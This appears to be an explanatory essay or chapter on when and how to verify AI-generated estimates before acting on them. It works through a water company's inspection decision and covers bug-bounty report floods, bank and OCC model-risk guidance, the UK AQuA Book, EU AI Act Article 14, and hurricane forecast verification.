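The inspection is worth most when waiting and replacing look about equally good. If a failure would cost £60 million, the company should replace the station even if the risk is only 2%, so the engineer's findings would not change the decision. The company should therefore confirm its £40 million estimate of that cost before paying for an inspection. If failure and early replacement each cost ten times as much, the choice would be just as close and the inspection would be worth £1.6 million.

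Real inspections are sometimes wrong, and errors quickly reduce their value. If the engineer correctly identifies 90% of the stations with a 2% risk and 90% of those with a 10% risk, the inspection is worth £84,000. If both rates fall to 80%, it is worth only £8,000. At 75% it is worth nothing, because enough risk remains after a reassuring result that the company should still replace the station.

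The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in cost. Waiting when the risk is 10% costs £3 million more on average than replacing, while replacing when the risk is 2% wastes £200,000. An inspection is worth £112,000 if the engineer notices every dangerous station but raises a false alarm about 30% of the others, and nothing if the engineer never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of the dangerous stations. A second chat model that shares the first one's errors could miss dangerous stations in the same way.

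The value of an inspection also depends on how long it takes and whether the company can still change its decision when the result arrives. Suppose the inspection takes a month and replacing the station after that month still costs an extra £1 million. The company runs the average risk while it waits, which lowers the value of a perfect inspection from £160,000 to about £93,000. If the contractor's offer expires today, a result that arrives in a month is no use for this decision.

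When a decision is easy to reverse, acting on a small scale can be the easiest way to check an estimate. A company that doubts an AI forecast of how many spare parts it will need can order one month's supply instead of a year's and see how many it uses, but it can't test an estimate of flood risk this way.

### Where the calculation runs into trouble

For rare disasters, nobody has enough records to calculate figures like the 80% and the 10%. Suppose the company also owns dams, and a model estimates the chance that one of them fails next year at 1 in 10,000. If the company has records of 2,000 years of dam operation (say, 40 dams for 50 years each) without a failure, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 1 in 670. It would take about 30,000 years of dam operation without a failure to support the model's estimate.

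Even a small chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate. Suppose the model puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that it overlooked something and the true risk is 1 in 100. The average risk is then about 2 in 10,000, twice the stated figure, though the 1% is also a guess. An engineer who estimated 1 in 10,000 could have overlooked something too, so this is no reason to prefer one source to the other. The company can do better by checking the parts that have records, such as gates and backup pumps, and by paying for flood warnings, which reduce the harm whatever the true risk is.

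Another difficulty arises when many small decisions share one error. Suppose the company uses a model to price 2,000 small repairs a year, and there is a 10% chance that the model's price list is wrong and makes the company overpay by £500 per repair. Checking the list costs £100 but saves only £50 on average on a single repair, so a manager responsible for one repair would sensibly skip it. Across all the repairs, a wrong list would cost the company £1 million, so the same check is worth £100,000 on average. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole price list, because no individual manager has a good reason to check it.

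Analysis used for many decisions may need more checking than any single decision would justify. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to producing and checking analysis, gives the example of population projections, which many departments use.

Checking a report can also take more work than producing it. Google pays outside researchers to report security flaws in its open-source software, but on 1 October 2026 it paused submissions about flaws in its products. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* quotes Google as saying that automated reports had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the reviewers. The project behind curl, a tool for transferring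 data, had already closed a similar programme in January after a flood of reports, including seven within 16 hours.

Deciding whether to believe an estimate involves similar arithmetic to deciding whether to believe a bug report. Suppose each bug report costs £200 in a reviewer's time, and learning about a real flaw is worth £2,000. If half of the reports are valid, each real flaw costs £400 to find. If only 5% are valid, each costs £4,000, and the company loses money by reading the reports.

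AI finds many real software flaws, so rejecting everything it produces would be a mistake. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026, began using the AI model Mythos around April, and fixed 966 flaws in September. It also reports that in a test by the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written repairs left open at least one way to exploit the flaw. So an organisation may have good reason to take an AI system's warning seriously and still check its proposed repair.

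AI can make some checks easier, for example by finding every failure in 200 stations' files. It is therefore too strong as a general rule to say, as the commentary in the Observer does, that AI has made answers easier to produce but no easier to verify. An organisation can also ask the sender to do more of the work. A bug programme could require a short test that demonstrates the flaw, and the water company could refuse any estimate that comes without its inputs and the page each one came from. These requirements help only if reviewers can check the attachments quickly, because a chat model can produce attachments too.

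### What banks, governments and the EU require

Only 25% of small and mid-market business owners had procedures for verifying AI-generated information before using it in decisions, according to a 2026 Nationwide survey cited by the Observer. Banks have had guidance on checking statistical models for much longer. In the United States, the main text from 2011 was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

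Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before they first use it. They assess its design and assumptions, and compare its output with what happened. The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The effort depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much business relies on it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Banks should also look for assumptions or data that several models share, as the water company's repair managers would have to do with the price list.

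This guidance doesn't cover generative AI, including chat models, or simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A bank manager who copied a chat model's 2% into a spreadsheet would therefore be using two tools outside its scope. The agencies leave each bank to choose controls for such tools through its own risk management. The guidance also isn't binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following the guidance.

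On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework that does cover generative AI. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by factors that include the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can move customers' money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

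The OCC's framework also addresses reviewers who approve everything. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output, and that large numbers of approvals can make oversight less effective. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough, because its behaviour can change afterwards. The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners, and it creates no new requirements for banks.

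The British guide is firmer. It requires all analysis to be "assured". The analyst who did the work must not be the one who formally checks it, even if the work is quick. The amount of checking depends on how much harm an error could do and how complex the analysis is. A new method needs more checking than one with a long record, and so does an analysis that is the only basis for a decision. If there isn't time for enough checking, staff should deal with the largest risks first and tell whoever commissioned the work about the rest.

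These rules also apply to AI, although the Government Analysis Function accepts that AI's inner workings make the risks harder to assess. A company that adopted the rules would have an engineer check the 2% before the board saw it, and the board paper would list what nobody had checked. Mistakes can still get through, as when Britain's Department for Education made an error in school funding for 2024–25 that its quality checks missed. The department then commissioned an independent review to find out why.

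In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawmakers have postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The National Law Review lists AI used in critical infrastructure and credit assessment among the stand-alone systems.

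Article 14 doesn't require anybody to verify each output of most high-risk systems before acting on it. The exception is systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anybody acts on it, though some uses in policing and border control can be exempt.

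Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Even if the water company operated in the EU, Article 14 probably wouldn't cover a manager who asks a general chat model for a budget figure, because the model wouldn't be controlling the water supply.

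### How hurricane forecasters came to rely on AI

The US National Hurricane Center gives AI forecasts real influence and can justify doing so. Every six hours during a storm, the center forecasts the storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results for 2025.

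For a storm's path, the error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also compares each error with that of a simple baseline called CLIPER5. This baseline knows how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving, but nothing about the state of the atmosphere. The center then calculates skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

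If the baseline misses by 200 miles and a forecast misses by 60, the skill is 70%. The center's own 2025 forecasts of Atlantic storm paths had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at two days.

That was the first season the center used the new AI models in live forecasting. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center tested the models first, and forecasters then consulted them alongside their other tools. Most older models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while the AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data. The two kinds make different errors, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement among five chat models.

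In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model predicted paths slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 hours to three days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the models on the same forecasts, so no model could look better because it faced easier storms. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two storms, so the comparison leaves them out. The season had only 13 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for one storm can share an error, so the 240 official forecasts provide less evidence than 240 independent ones would. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) strengthens the case with a second season, reporting that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had again predicted paths more accurately than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific.

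The center also avoids judging a model by a single storm. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, was very hard to predict, and slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, show that DeepMind's model predicted the storm's path at least as well as the official forecast. Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, calls the result promising but notes that traditional models did better on other storms.

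He also describes the official forecast as more skilful than any single model. This was no longer quite true of short-range Atlantic paths in 2025, and the 2026 results raise the question of whether forecasters should change DeepMind's predicted path less often. They still have to forecast a storm's strength and size and explain the danger to people in its way.

The water company could copy much of this procedure. Its equivalent of CLIPER5 is the 4% failure rate for stations of this age. The main difference is that the hurricane center learns within five days whether a forecast was right, while the company has to wait a year. In the meantime, the company could have both the system and the engineers make forecasts for all 200 stations, without letting the system's forecasts affect any decision.
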